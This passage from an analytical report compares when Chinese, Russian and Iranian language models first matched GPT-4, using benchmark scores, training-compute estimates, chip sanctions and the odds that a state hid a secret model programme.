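Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian model to fit the index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report on the change by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry, dated 4 November 2026. Previously, Epoch estimated uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from its benchmark results and refitting the index to each. The new method directly produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch reports the average of that range with a 90% interval. The two anchors are still 130 and 150. Epoch now requires at least four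 scores that are not near zero or full marks before it rates a model.

The figures of seven and 14 months and all the scores used here predate this change. A new method could easily change the order of DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2-72B, since an ordinary update already did. It is much less likely to move the date of the match to within a six-month pause, because that would require closing a gap of about 14 points.

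### Models the index leaves out

A more serious weakness is that some of the best candidates have no score. Epoch AI acknowledged when introducing the index that it prioritizes frontier models and that its coverage of smaller ones is "spottier". No Chinese model released between Yi-34B in November 2023 and DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024 has a usable score in the 2025 table, so the table could be missing an earlier match from those six months.

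Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B, from February 2024, has no score but was probably behind GPT-4. Its successor, Qwen2-72B, used more than twice as much training compute and only just reached GPT-4's level in June 2024. If Qwen1.5-72B did equal GPT-4, the lag was under 11 months. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model of November 2023 also lacks a score, and it used less compute than either Qwen model.

Closed models are harder to rule out as earlier matches for GPT-4, because outsiders could not download and test them. Epoch's table has no score for any version of Ernie, nor for GLM-4, the Zhipu model of January 2024 that used a little over half of GPT-4's compute. If GLM-4 was as good as GPT-4, the lag was ten months. If Li was right about Ernie 4.0 in October 2023, the lag was seven months. Either is possible, although the evidence for Ernie consists mostly of Baidu's own claims. In both cases, the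 Chinese model would have matched GPT-4 after the end of September 2023.

Other biases probably make Chinese models look better than they were. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that many scores on older benchmarks come from the developers' own reports, which leave the same room for flattering results as C-Eval's leaderboard did. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones, tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. If tuning inflated DeepSeek-V2's score by even two points, the first Chinese model to match GPT-4 would instead be Qwen2-72B, in June 2024. If it inflated every Chinese score by that much, the first would be Qwen2.5-72B, in September, which would still be ahead of GPT-4 after the deduction.

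Language may have the opposite effect. The index relies heavily on mathematics, coding and reasoning tests, mostly in English, and knowing Chinese history or writing good Chinese adds little to a model's score. A Chinese company choosing a chatbot in early 2024 might reasonably have found a domestic model as useful as GPT-4. But the pause letter concerned powerful general-purpose systems, for which reasoning and coding matter more.

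### GPT-4's age and its American rivals

OpenAI's system card, the safety document it published with GPT-4, says that the model finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release. The first Chinese model to match GPT-4 came almost 21 months after that training ended.

Adding seven months to every estimate would overstate the lag, however. DeepSeek also needed time between finishing its model and releasing it, though probably less than seven months. The version that scores 125.8 is also the one OpenAI released after months of testing and adjustment. The gap in the ability to train such a model was therefore more than 14 months but less than 21.

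Other American companies were also slow to match GPT-4, which makes China's lag even harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year, while no later model led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended that lead in early 2024. DeepSeek-V2 followed about two months later. Meta had far more money than DeepSeek and no trouble buying Nvidia's chips, but it didn't release a model at GPT-4's level until July 2024, two months after DeepSeek.

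The 14-month lag therefore reflects OpenAI's lead over everyone at least as much as China's weakness. This supports the view of the pause letter's critics that Chinese developers were serious competitors, since the best of them was ahead of Meta. But it also makes a rapid Chinese catch-up in 2023 less plausible, because well-supplied American companies trying to match GPT-4 could not do it in six months either.

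DeepSeek-V2 also shows that chips were not the only obstacle. Epoch estimates its training compute at 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's. A cluster of 10,000 A100s running at 45% of top speed could do that training in just over eight days, and some Chinese companies had chips on that scale in 2023. They apparently did not yet know how to build so good a model with so little computation, and neither did anyone else.

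### The gap from 2024 to 2026

After GPT-4, Chinese developers caught up with new American models much faster. The table applies Epoch's one-point rule to the mid-2026 scores of some leading American models.

| American model | Released | First Chinese match | Released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 14.8 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 3.0 months |
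| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 5.7 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | July 2025 | 4.0 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 7.5 months |

These lags average about six and a half months, close to Epoch's seven, but hardly any of them is near the average. The lag for GPT-4 is more than twice the average, and the next four are all below it. The gap then seems to have widened again. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus came within a point of GPT-5 at the end of March 2026, nearly eight months after GPT-5's release.

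DeepSeek-R1 convinced many people abroad that China had caught up. DeepSeek presented R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, as on a par with OpenAI's o1. If that claim was right, the lag in January 2025 was about six weeks. On the index, however, R1 scored three points below o1, and only the updated version in May matched it. Relying on a developer's claim instead of a broad set of tests can therefore make the estimated lag four months shorter.

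The rule for deciding when a model has caught up matters nearly as much. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average between January and May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher raises the average lag to six months.

The gap is smaller still when measured by user preference. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2026) found American and Chinese models near parity in blind votes. But such votes distinguish poorly between good models, as the Chinese results from 2023 showed, and two models can be almost equally popular while one is months ahead at programming.

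The US government reported a larger gap. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark, with the widest lead in software engineering and cybersecurity. The centre has an obvious national interest in the result, but its use of DeepSeek alone to represent China probably matters more, because it made China look further behind than it was. DeepSeek's V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model it tested, scores 138.5 on Epoch's 2025 scale, while a model Alibaba released a month earlier scores 145.3.

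Sources also disagree about how Chinese developers kept up. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

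If the official is right, Chinese companies working alone would have been further behind since 2024 than the measured lags show. A developer that learns from a stronger model's answers can follow closely without being able to take the lead. The accusations do not change the dates in the table, because a model that matches GPT-5 counts as a match even if it was distilled. But they do matter for predicting what would happen if the leader stopped releasing models.

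### Why a small gap later does not prove a small gap in 2023

Chinese models were 14 months behind in 2023, according to a measurement of that year's gap. Their four-month lag in 2025 therefore doesn't show that Schmidt and Ackman were right in 2023, and an average over several years is not a reason to reject the 2023 figure.

The same gap in points also represents fewer months when progress is faster. According to Epoch AI, the frontier advanced by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without that kind of reasoning. Eight points are therefore about seven months of progress at the faster pace and 16 months at the slower one. In early 2026 the best open-weight models were about eight points behind the frontier, almost exactly as far behind as Yi-34B was behind GPT-4 in November 2023. But Yi-34B was released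 nearly eight months after GPT-4, and Chinese developers took another six months to close the remaining gap with GPT-4.

Chinese developers had also changed. In March 2023 the best-documented Chinese models were only at about the scale of GPT-3. By early 2025 DeepSeek and Alibaba had trained several generations of large models, could study more published research, and had learned to get much more from each chip. Their lag may therefore have been much larger in 2023 than in 2025.

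The 14-month lag behind GPT-4 is also poor evidence about the gap in 2026, when Chinese developers were matching American models in about half that time.

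## Judging Russia's developers

Russia was not near the frontier in 2023. Its best-documented language model used less than a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute, and in early 2024 its leading chatbot was only about as good as GPT-3.5, even in Russian. A Russian model probably first matched the original GPT-4 around March 2025, two years after GPT-4's release. That date is less certain than the equivalent date for China because Russian developers have published fewer results, and very few from 2023.

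### What Russia had in 2022 and 2023

Yandex, Russia's main search company, released a language model with open weights in June 2022. According to Yandex's *YaLM 100B*, it had 100 billion parameters and took 65 days to train on 800 A100 chips. Analytics India Magazine adds that it processed 300 billion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × 100 billion × 300 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP

GPT-4 used about 117 times as much training compute as YaLM-100B, but YaLM-100B was still a serious effort. Silicon Republic's *Russia's Yandex gives public access to GPT-like large language model* reported Yandex's claim that no larger model of its kind was freely available for English. YaLM-100B also used more than half as much training compute as GLM-130B, the strongest open Chinese model of 2022, so by this measure Russia was not far behind China in the middle of that year. But Zhipu then increased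 its training compute about 40-fold in 17 months, and no Russian developer is known to have done anything similar.

Yandex also used its chips inefficiently. At full speed, 800 A100s could have performed 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 65 days, so the training used about 13% of the cluster's capacity. Inspur, in China, had reached 45%. Even at Inspur's efficiency, Yandex's 800 chips would have needed almost six years to train GPT-4.

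In spring 2023 Yandex added a successor model, YandexGPT, to its voice assistant Alice. Turing Post's *Russia's Stride in AI* credits the model with better training data and more tuning on example answers, but Yandex did not release the weights.

The other main developer was Sber, a state-owned bank turned technology company. It had built a series of Russian models called ruGPT and an image generator, Kandinsky, which has little bearing on whether Russia could match GPT-4. Its chatbot, GigaChat, began testing in April 2023, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Dubow (2023), in *Putin Wants Russia to Win the Artificial Intelligence Race*, put GigaChat at 18 billion parameters, compared with an estimated 1.76 trillion for GPT-4. OpenAI never confirmed the GPT-4 figure, and size is a poor guide to ability. By the end of the year, HSE University was describing a version of GigaChat with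 29 billion parameters.

The table gives estimates of how much compute Sber's models could have used, based on the generous assumption that each was trained on 9.5 trillion tokens, the amount Sber later reported for a newer model.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | GPT-4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaLM-100B | Yandex | June 2022 | 100 billion | 1.8 × 10²³ | 117 |
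| GigaChat | Sber | April 2023 | 18 billion | Up to 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 20 or more |
| YandexGPT | Yandex | Spring 2023 | Not published | Unknown | Unknown |
| ruGPT-3.5 | Sber | 2023 | 13 billion | Up to 7.4 × 10²³ | 28 or more |
| GigaChat, updated | Sber | Late 2023 | 29 billion | Up to 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 13 or more |

A third company, Sistemma, announced a ChatGPT competitor in March 2023, the month of the pause letter. It said the model was based on "research from Stanford", which CEPA and Turing Post took to mean Alpaca, which Stanford researchers had made by adjusting a Meta model. If they were right, Sistemma had adapted an American model rather than trained its own.

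### Tests in Russian

Sber's models did badly on the first broad Russian-language benchmark, which Sber's own researchers helped to build. *MERA* (Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on logic, mathematics, general knowledge, school exams and programming. People averaged 88.7 out of 100, and random guessing scored 20.5. The best model, a small one from the French company Mistral, scored 40.0. Sber's ruGPT-3.5 scored 20.8, hardly better than guessing, although it had nearly twice as many parameters as Mistral's model. On simple arithmetic, ruGPT-3.5 got 2.9% right, while Mistral's model got 95.0% and a Chinese model with 6 billion parameters got 95.1%.

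These results are fairly credible because they embarrassed the people who published them, most of whom worked for SaluteDevices, the Sber company that also develops GigaChat. Neither ruGPT-3.5 nor Mistral's model had been tuned to follow instructions.

The results from Fenogenova and colleagues do not show how far Russia's best systems were from GPT-4, because they include no scores for GigaChat, YandexGPT or YaLM-100B. The researchers also could not test GPT-4, because their software needed the probabilities a model assigns to different answers, which OpenAI did not provide.

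Other comparisons from the period provide less evidence. Dubow found that Russian technology bloggers overwhelmingly preferred ChatGPT to domestic chatbots, although GigaChat seemed to do better in long Russian conversations. At a conference in late 2023, a Sber vice president announced that GigaChat had scored 67 on the national school exam in social studies, while that year's pupils averaged 56.4. The score is respectable, but Sber ran the test itself and chose a subject that rewards knowledge of Russian law and society.

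The most useful comparison came a few months later. Dubow (2024), in *Russian AI Isn't Good Enough for Its Own Disinformation*, reports that a new version of GigaChat, released in early 2024, performed on par with GPT-3.5 on a set of Russian-language questions. By then, a six-month pause starting in March 2023 would have been over for at least three months. As with the Chinese models tested in Chinese, the gap in general ability was probably wider than on these questions.

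### When a Russian model matched GPT-4

MERA became more useful in September 2024, when its organizers revised the tasks and added support for models that outsiders can use only through a company's servers. AI Alliance's *A new version of the MERA large language model benchmark* (2024) reported results for dozens of new models, including some of OpenAI's. The original GPT-4 and YandexGPT still do not appear to have scores, but GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship of May 2024, is a reasonable substitute for the former. The new scores run from 0 to 1 and cannot be compared with those from January.

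| Model | Developer | Date of result or release | MERA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 0.570 |
| GigaChat Max | Sber | October 2024 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Released May 2024 | 0.642 |
| GigaChat 2 Max | Sber | March 2025 | 0.670 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Released February 2025 | 0.682 |
| GigaChat-3.1-Ultra | Sber | March 2026 | 0.712 |
| People | – | – | 0.852 |

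In October 2024, Sber's best model was slightly ahead of OpenAI's small, cheap model and well behind OpenAI's flagship. Five months later, Sber's GigaChat 2 Max passed GPT-4o. *Sber Launches GigaChat 2.0* (2025), on the Russian news site www1.ru, repeated Sber's claim to lead in the Russian language.

More than half of that lead over GPT-4o comes from one of the 15 tasks, a set of arithmetic problems with altered rules. GigaChat 2 Max scored 0.963 on it, and GPT-4o scored 0.729. Sber's small open model, which uses only 3.3 billion parameters per token, also beat GPT-4o on this task, with 0.853, although its overall score was 0.13 lower than GPT-4o's. This suggests that Sber had trained its models on similar problems. MERA's rules prohibit training on the benchmark's own data, but not on similar questions.

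Results in English point to roughly the same date. *GigaChat Family* (Minkin, Baskov and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Sber's developers, reports that GigaChat 2 Max scored 86.0% on MMLU, 95.6% on the school mathematics test GSM8K and 87.1% on HumanEval, a programming test. OpenAI had reported 86.4%, 92.0% and 67.0% for GPT-4 in March 2023. March 2025 is therefore a fair estimate of when a Russian model first matched GPT-4, a lag of 24 months. Sber's scores are self-reported, and by 2025 the questions in all three tests had been public for years, so the true lag may be longer. It could be somewhat shorter if a version of YandexGPT matched GPT-4 earlier.

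Sber's previous model, GigaChat Max, had not reached that level. *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language* (Dubow, 2025) notes that it scored 80% on MMLU in November 2024, and argues that Russian models trailed foreign ones even in Russian. The article wrongly calls MMLU a mathematics test and gives GigaChat Max 20 billion parameters, which is the size of Sber's small open model. But its conclusion agrees with the MERA scores, where GigaChat Max was well below GPT-4o.

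The article also states that code from the Chinese company DeepSeek "forms the basis" for GigaChat Max, but *GigaChat Family* describes models trained from scratch with design ideas from DeepSeek's published research. If Sber had instead started from DeepSeek's trained model, GigaChat would not count as a Russian match.

Users seem to have been less impressed than the benchmarks suggest. In late 2025 the best Russian model ranked 25th in Russian on LM Arena, the blind-voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, even behind older versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The ranking comes from a Wall Street Journal article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

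### Chips, engineers and money

Yandex trained YaLM-100B on American chips, which Russia could no longer buy directly after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Nvidia stopped selling there, and the United States, Taiwan and South Korea banned exports of advanced chips to Russia. By 2024, according to the Journal's analysis of trade data, Russian imports of graphics processors and similar chips were 84% below their pre-war level. China and Hong Kong supplied 92% of those imports, up from 22% in 2021.

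The sanctions did not completely cut off Russian developers from new chips. MERA's *GigaChat Max* lists five Nvidia H100s as the hardware for Sber's test in October 2024, and by 2026 Sber was using 32 H100s to test a larger model. Nvidia released the H100 after the invasion, so these chips were not stock from before it. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive now in London, told the Journal that the crucial problem was buying chips "at scale".

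Russia had some large computers. Sber had bought Nvidia supercomputers before the war, and in September 2023 Moscow State University opened one with a peak of 400 "AI" petaFLOPS, or 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If the university's machine could train a model at 45% of that speed, it would have needed about 3.7 years to do the computation used to train GPT-4. Daniel Petre may well have been right that the Russians would not pause, but six months of work on machines like these would not have produced a GPT-4.

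Many engineers had also left. Russian officials have acknowledged that at least 100,000 IT specialists went abroad in 2022 and did not return. This admission is somewhat credible because it was embarrassing to make. Anna Fedosova, who used to work in Russian technology and now runs a start-up in Prague, estimated for the Journal that 70% to 80% of Russia's most talented AI workers had left. She did not explain how she reached that figure, and emigrants may overestimate how many others have left.

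Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture capital in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. These figures exaggerate the difference in research funding, because Sber and Yandex could pay for research out of their own profits. They do show that Russia had few start-ups like China's DeepSeek and Zhipu.

Sanctions and emigration cannot explain the whole gap. Yandex trained YaLM-100B on chips it already had and released it just four months after the invasion, but the model was only at about the scale of GPT-3. The war mainly made it harder for Russia to catch up afterwards.

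### What Russian companies and propagandists used

In December 2023 the consultancy Yakov & Partners and Yandex published *Artificial Intelligence in Russia*, a survey of technology chiefs at large Russian companies. It reported usage rates of 100% for OpenAI's models, 80% for YandexGPT and more than 40% for Kandinsky. These rates presumably cover only the companies that used generative AI, which were 20% of the total.

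The result is significant because Yandex, which was selling a rival product, co-wrote the survey, and because OpenAI's service was hard to get. Dubow writes that Russia banned ChatGPT, but according to Turing Post, the service itself excluded Russians, who needed software to disguise their location and a foreign phone number to register. Companies went to that trouble even though most also used YandexGPT. YandexGPT was not necessarily poor at everything, since some companies may have wanted OpenAI's models only for English or for writing code.

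Russian propagandists made the same choice. In May 2024 OpenAI disclosed that two Russian influence campaigns had used its models. One, Doppelganger, produced articles in several languages for cloned news websites. The other, which OpenAI named Bad Grammar, wrote political comments in English and Russian for the messaging service Telegram and debugged the program that posted them. Dubow treats the campaigns' use of OpenAI's models as proof that Russian AI was not good enough even in Russian.

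Another explanation is censorship. GigaChat and Alice refused to answer questions about the war, so a propagandist could not easily have used them to write comments on Ukraine, even if their Russian was good. But censorship does not explain the programming, because there was no reason for a censored chatbot to refuse it.

By 2026 ordinary users had moved to domestic services. www1.ru's *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (2026) gives Yandex's Alice AI a 67% share in the first quarter, DeepSeek 29% and ChatGPT 7%. These shares are weak evidence of which model is best, because restricted access lowers ChatGPT's share and Alice comes with products that many Russians already use.

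### The case for Russia, and its position by 2026

Much of the harshest criticism in English comes from Ben Dubow. He wrote the three Moscow Times articles cited above and CEPA's analysis, so the four pieces should count as one opinion. The Journal's main sources had emigrated, but an executive still in Moscow agreed with them that Russia could not catch up.

Russia also had strengths. Even Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, credits it with a highly qualified workforce and a history of technological breakthroughs, and blames weak property rights and courts for its failure to profit from them. Sergey Markov, who led research at Sber's device company, told Turing Post that GigaChat appeared so quickly because Sber already had trained models, large amounts of data, computing infrastructure and strong research teams. This explains well how Sber launched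 a chatbot within five months of ChatGPT, but Markov did not say that GigaChat was as good as GPT-4.

Russian officials went further and told the Journal in 2025 that domestic models rivalled foreign ones. That was partly true on MERA by then, but it isn't evidence about 2023. None of these sources, even those most favourable to Russia, supports the claim that a Russian developer was within six months of GPT-4 in 2023.

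Sber has kept improving its models since. MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture of experts with 702 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active at a time, a design close to DeepSeek-V3's. Its score of 0.712 put it 22nd in March 2026, whereas GigaChat 2 Max had once ranked seventh with 0.670. GigaChat 2 Pro, a smaller model from the same family, fell from ninth to 38th with its score unchanged, because so many better models had been added.

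MERA's original text benchmark may now understate Russia's distance from the frontier. MERA (2026) explained that its organizers replaced the benchmark in September 2026 because the strongest models had reached or passed human scores on several of the old tests and were becoming hard to tell apart. Yandex also chose a modest comparison for its new business model, Alice AI LLM Flash. According to www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026), Yandex advertised in May 2026 that the model beat GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, in 56% of cases, on tasks that Yandex chose.

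## Judging Iran's developers and the chance of secret programmes

Iran was much further from the frontier than Russia. Its largest known training run from 2023 used less than a thirty-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and most Persian chatbots were American or French models with some extra training. But published work cannot rule out that a government kept a stronger model secret. This is very unlikely for Iran and Russia but harder to dismiss for China.

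### Persian models up to 2024

ParsBERT, an early Iranian language model, had 110 million parameters and could not hold a conversation. It was built to classify text and pick out names, and *ParsBERT* (2020) reports that it beat a multilingual model of the same type at these tasks. A later model of this kind, AriaBERT, had 355 million parameters.

In December 2023 Abbasi, Ghafouri and colleagues (2023), in *PersianLLaMA*, presented what they called the first large Persian language model. They trained a version with 7 billion parameters from scratch, using two A100 chips for 12 days. If both chips had run at top speed throughout, the total would be:

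2 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 1,036,800 seconds ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

GPT-4 used at least 32,000 times as much compute. By the usual rule of thumb, the smaller amount is enough to train the model on only about 15 billion tokens, or two per parameter, compared with about 20 per parameter for Chinchilla.

For their larger version, with 13 billion parameters, Abbasi and colleagues did not start from scratch. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, on top of Meta's Llama 2. Other Persian developers took similar short cuts:

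| Model | Year | Parameters | Foreign model it was built on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParsBERT | 2020 | 110 million | None |
| PersianLLaMA, smaller version | 2023 | 7 billion | None |
| PersianLLaMA, larger version | 2023 | 13 billion | Llama 2 (Meta) |
| Maral | 2023 | 7 billion | Mistral 7B (Mistral, France) |
| PersianMind | 2024 | 7 billion | Llama 2 |
| Dorna | 2024 | 8 billion | Llama 3 (Meta) |
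| AVA | 2024 | 8 billion | Llama 3 |

PersianMind's developers added 10,000 Persian word pieces to Llama 2's vocabulary and trained the model on 2 billion tokens of Persian. Meta had already trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, a thousand times as many, so nearly all the work behind PersianMind was American. The practice of adapting foreign models continued, and all six Persian-adapted models tested in *TARAZ* (2026) were built this way.

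### How the Persian models compared with GPT-4

The most useful test is *Khayyam Challenge (PersianMMLU)* (Ghahroodi, Nouri and colleagues, 2024), which researchers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran built from Iranian school and university entrance exams. They gave nine models 20,192 four-option questions. The table adds the same correction for guessing as for the Chinese exams.

| | Correct answers | Corrected for guessing |
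|---|---|---|
| Students | 77% | 69% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 33% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 43% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36% | 15% |
| XVERSE-13B | 31% | 8% |
| PersianMind | 28% | 4% |

GPT-4 did poorly by the standards of Iranian students, but PersianMind did barely better than chance. It even scored below XVERSE-13B, a model from a Shenzhen company that covers more than 40 languages. As with the Chinese models, losing in the developers' own language is good evidence that they were behind the frontier.

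PersianMind did better in Persian reading comprehension, where it performed about as well as GPT-3.5, according to *Persian-Phi* (2025). But a reading test supplies a passage that contains the answer, so it demands much less knowledge and reasoning than an exam. Small models can do well on such narrow tasks. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Persian* (Abaskohi, Baruni and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 was the best model overall, but that small models trained for a single task often beat it at that task. Iranian researchers could evidently build good specialist tools, but building a general-purpose model is a different skill. In *MELAC* (2025), OpenAI's models still led on Persian tasks, even against models tuned for Persian.

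### Iran's computers and state plans

Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran launched Simorgh, then Iran's most powerful supercomputer, in May 2021. Data Center Dynamics' *Iran launches its most powerful supercomputer built with black market tech* gives the state media's figure of 0.56 petaflops, which nobody had independently verified. The university gives 5 petaflops, expandable to 10. At full speed, the machine would have needed about 1,200 years to train GPT-4 at 0.56 petaflops, or 67 years at 10. Both times may be too long, because supercomputer ratings usually refer to high-precision arithmetic, and chips do the lower-precision arithmetic of AI training much faster. But even if that made training thirty times faster, it would still take more than two years at 10 petaflops.

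The price is probably a better guide than the speeds. Simorgh cost about $4.5 million, according to HPCwire's *Iran Launches Simorgh Supercomputer* (2021). *Report on Frontier Model Training* puts the hardware needed for GPT-4 at roughly $500 million, or 111 times as much. Lee (2025) reports in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that OpenAI's training run took 90 to 100 days. With a 111th of the hardware, the same run would take almost 30 years.

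American sanctions help to explain the small scale. Tom's Hardware's *Iran Reveals Simorgh Supercomputer, Says Another Is Imminent* notes that the sanctions cover the processors and graphics chips used in most supercomputers, and that it was unclear where the university had got its parts. Chinese companies could legally buy A100s until October 2022, but Iranian buyers had to smuggle them. They had some success, and TechTarget's *Iran says it's building an AI supercomputer despite sanctions* remarks that trade restrictions had not stopped Iran from getting what it needed for such machines. But the parts smuggled for a university computer would have been far too few to train GPT-4.

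In March 2025 Iran presented a national AI platform built by nearly 100 researchers. Iran International quotes an assurance that it used no foreign API (a connection to another company's model) and would keep working if the internet were cut off. The underlying model could still be a foreign one with open weights. Hossein Asadi, who represented Sharif University in the project, admitted that Iran was not doing well in AI compared with other countries in the region. Iranian officials seldom play down their technology, so his admission deserves more weight than the claim in Press TV's *Iran ranks among world's top 14 nations in AI knowledge creation* (2026). "Knowledge creation" seems to mean scientific output, which is weak evidence about large models. A planned national "GPU farm" for training was also facing delays, according to Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training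 by late September*.

### Iranian hackers and American models

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft said they had caught five state-linked hacking groups using OpenAI's services. One, which Microsoft calls Crimson Sandstorm, was Iranian. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reports that the group sought help with writing code, drafting text probably meant for deceptive emails, and finding ways for malware to escape detection. OpenAI closed the accounts and described the help its models gave with such work as "limited, incremental". OpenAI had a commercial reason to play down the danger, but neither company had found a significant attack that used the models, according to The Record's *OpenAI shuts down accounts linked to 5 nation-state hacking groups*.

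Google reported more activity a year later. It described Iranian state-backed hackers as the "heaviest users of Gemini", its own model, among the groups it tracked (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). One group, APT42, accounted for more than 30% of the Iranian use. Google found that hackers in general were working faster but not yet doing anything new. That had changed by November 2025, when Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) described malware that used AI while running. It presented this as a trend among attackers generally, not as an Iranian speciality.

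A hacker who uses Gemini reveals his work to an American company. Someone with an equally good domestic model would have a strong reason to avoid that, so the Iranian groups probably had no such model. But two of the five groups OpenAI caught were Chinese, even though China had several respectable chatbots by then. Google and OpenAI also see only their own users, so neither would have noticed an Iranian unit that used only a secret model.

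### What a secret GPT-4 would have required

The claim that a state could have hidden a strong model is hard to test directly, but one can ask what such a project would have needed in 2022 and 2023 and who would have noticed it.

| Requirement | Amount for a run like GPT-4's | Possible traces |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 18,000 A100s for 95 days, at 45% of top speed | Orders, customs records, smuggling cases |
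| Money | About $500 million for hardware | Budgets, suppliers' accounts |
| Power | 19 megawatts | Substations and cooling equipment |
| Staff | Engineers with experience of very large runs | Recruitment, researchers who stop publishing, emigrants' accounts |
| Practice | Earlier models at smaller scales | Papers, products, test results |

The power figure comes from Epoch AI. A government willing to take longer could have used less equipment: 5,000 A100s would have finished the run in just under a year and drawn roughly a quarter of the power. But to match GPT-4 by the end of September 2023, that run would have had to start in the autumn of 2022, before most governments had seen from ChatGPT why they might want such a model.

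Some of these traces are faint, even in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as an independent check on what companies disclose. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a data centre in Inner Mongolia, uses images of the site and its cooling equipment to help support an estimate of 170 megawatts. But that is nine times the 19 megawatts that GPT-4's training drew, and Huawei does not hide the site. A 19-megawatt hall in 2022 could have passed for an ordinary data centre, and an image of the roof does not reveal what the computers inside are doing.

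A developer can keep a finished model secret for a while much more easily than it can hide the years of work leading up to it. GPT-4 existed for about seven months before OpenAI announced it, but OpenAI's ability to build such a model was already known, because it had published GPT-3 and publicly described the supercomputer it designed with Microsoft.

### When finding nothing is evidence

Failing to find a programme counts against its existence only to the extent that a real one would have shown up. Let p be the chance one gave to a secret programme before looking, and m the chance that a real programme would leave no visible trace. If nobody finds a trace, the chance becomes:

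pm ÷ (pm + 1 − p)

Suppose, again using invented numbers, that p is 5%. If a real programme would escape notice only one time in ten (m = 10%), finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If it would escape eight times in ten (m = 80%), the chance falls only to 4%. Estimating m separately for chips, power and staff and then multiplying the results would understate m, because a government that is good at hiding one is probably good at hiding the others.

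The chance of a secret Iranian programme was tiny to begin with. Such a programme would have had to smuggle in thousands of A100s and spend around 100 times the price of Iran's Simorgh supercomputer. The cost alone would not have ruled this out, and Iran has hidden large projects before, including its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which an opposition group exposed in 2002. But Iran also lacked people who had trained large models. PersianLLaMA's developers had two A100s, and some of them worked at Imam Hossein Comprehensive University, which the Revolutionary Guards run. The Guards may have hidden a huge cluster from their own university's researchers, but nothing suggests that they did.

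Russia had better engineers and more chips than Iran, but Yandex trained its largest known model on 800 A100s, less than a twentieth of what a run like GPT-4's would have needed, and Russia lost its legal supply of new chips in early 2022. Sber was the natural home for a state project, and its researchers were still publishing embarrassing results for ruGPT-3.5 in January 2024. A long-kept secret is also less likely because many engineers emigrated, and some of them would probably have heard of a project that needed most of the country's best chips.

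China is different, because a secret programme there would not have needed to acquire anything unusual, so finding no trace of extra hardware is almost no evidence against one. High-Flyer alone owned about 10,000 A100s, and Chinese companies and universities employed plenty of people who had trained models at the scale of GPT-3. Outsiders could know that the chips existed without knowing how they were used, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the American government lacks the information to tell how China uses its computing power.

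Chinese developers' behaviour is better evidence. Epoch AI estimates that Baidu used 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which is about twice the estimate based on GPT-3's amount of text but only a twentieth of GPT-4's total. When Zhipu reached more than half of GPT-4's compute, it put the model on sale. Companies could win customers and investors by announcing that they had matched GPT-4, and Baidu did so on thin evidence. A military laboratory would not have had that motive, but it would have had to do in secret, with a smaller pool of staff, what Google and Meta could not do quickly with far more money. General Nakasone, who had access to secret intelligence, told Congress in March 2023 that the United States was ahead.

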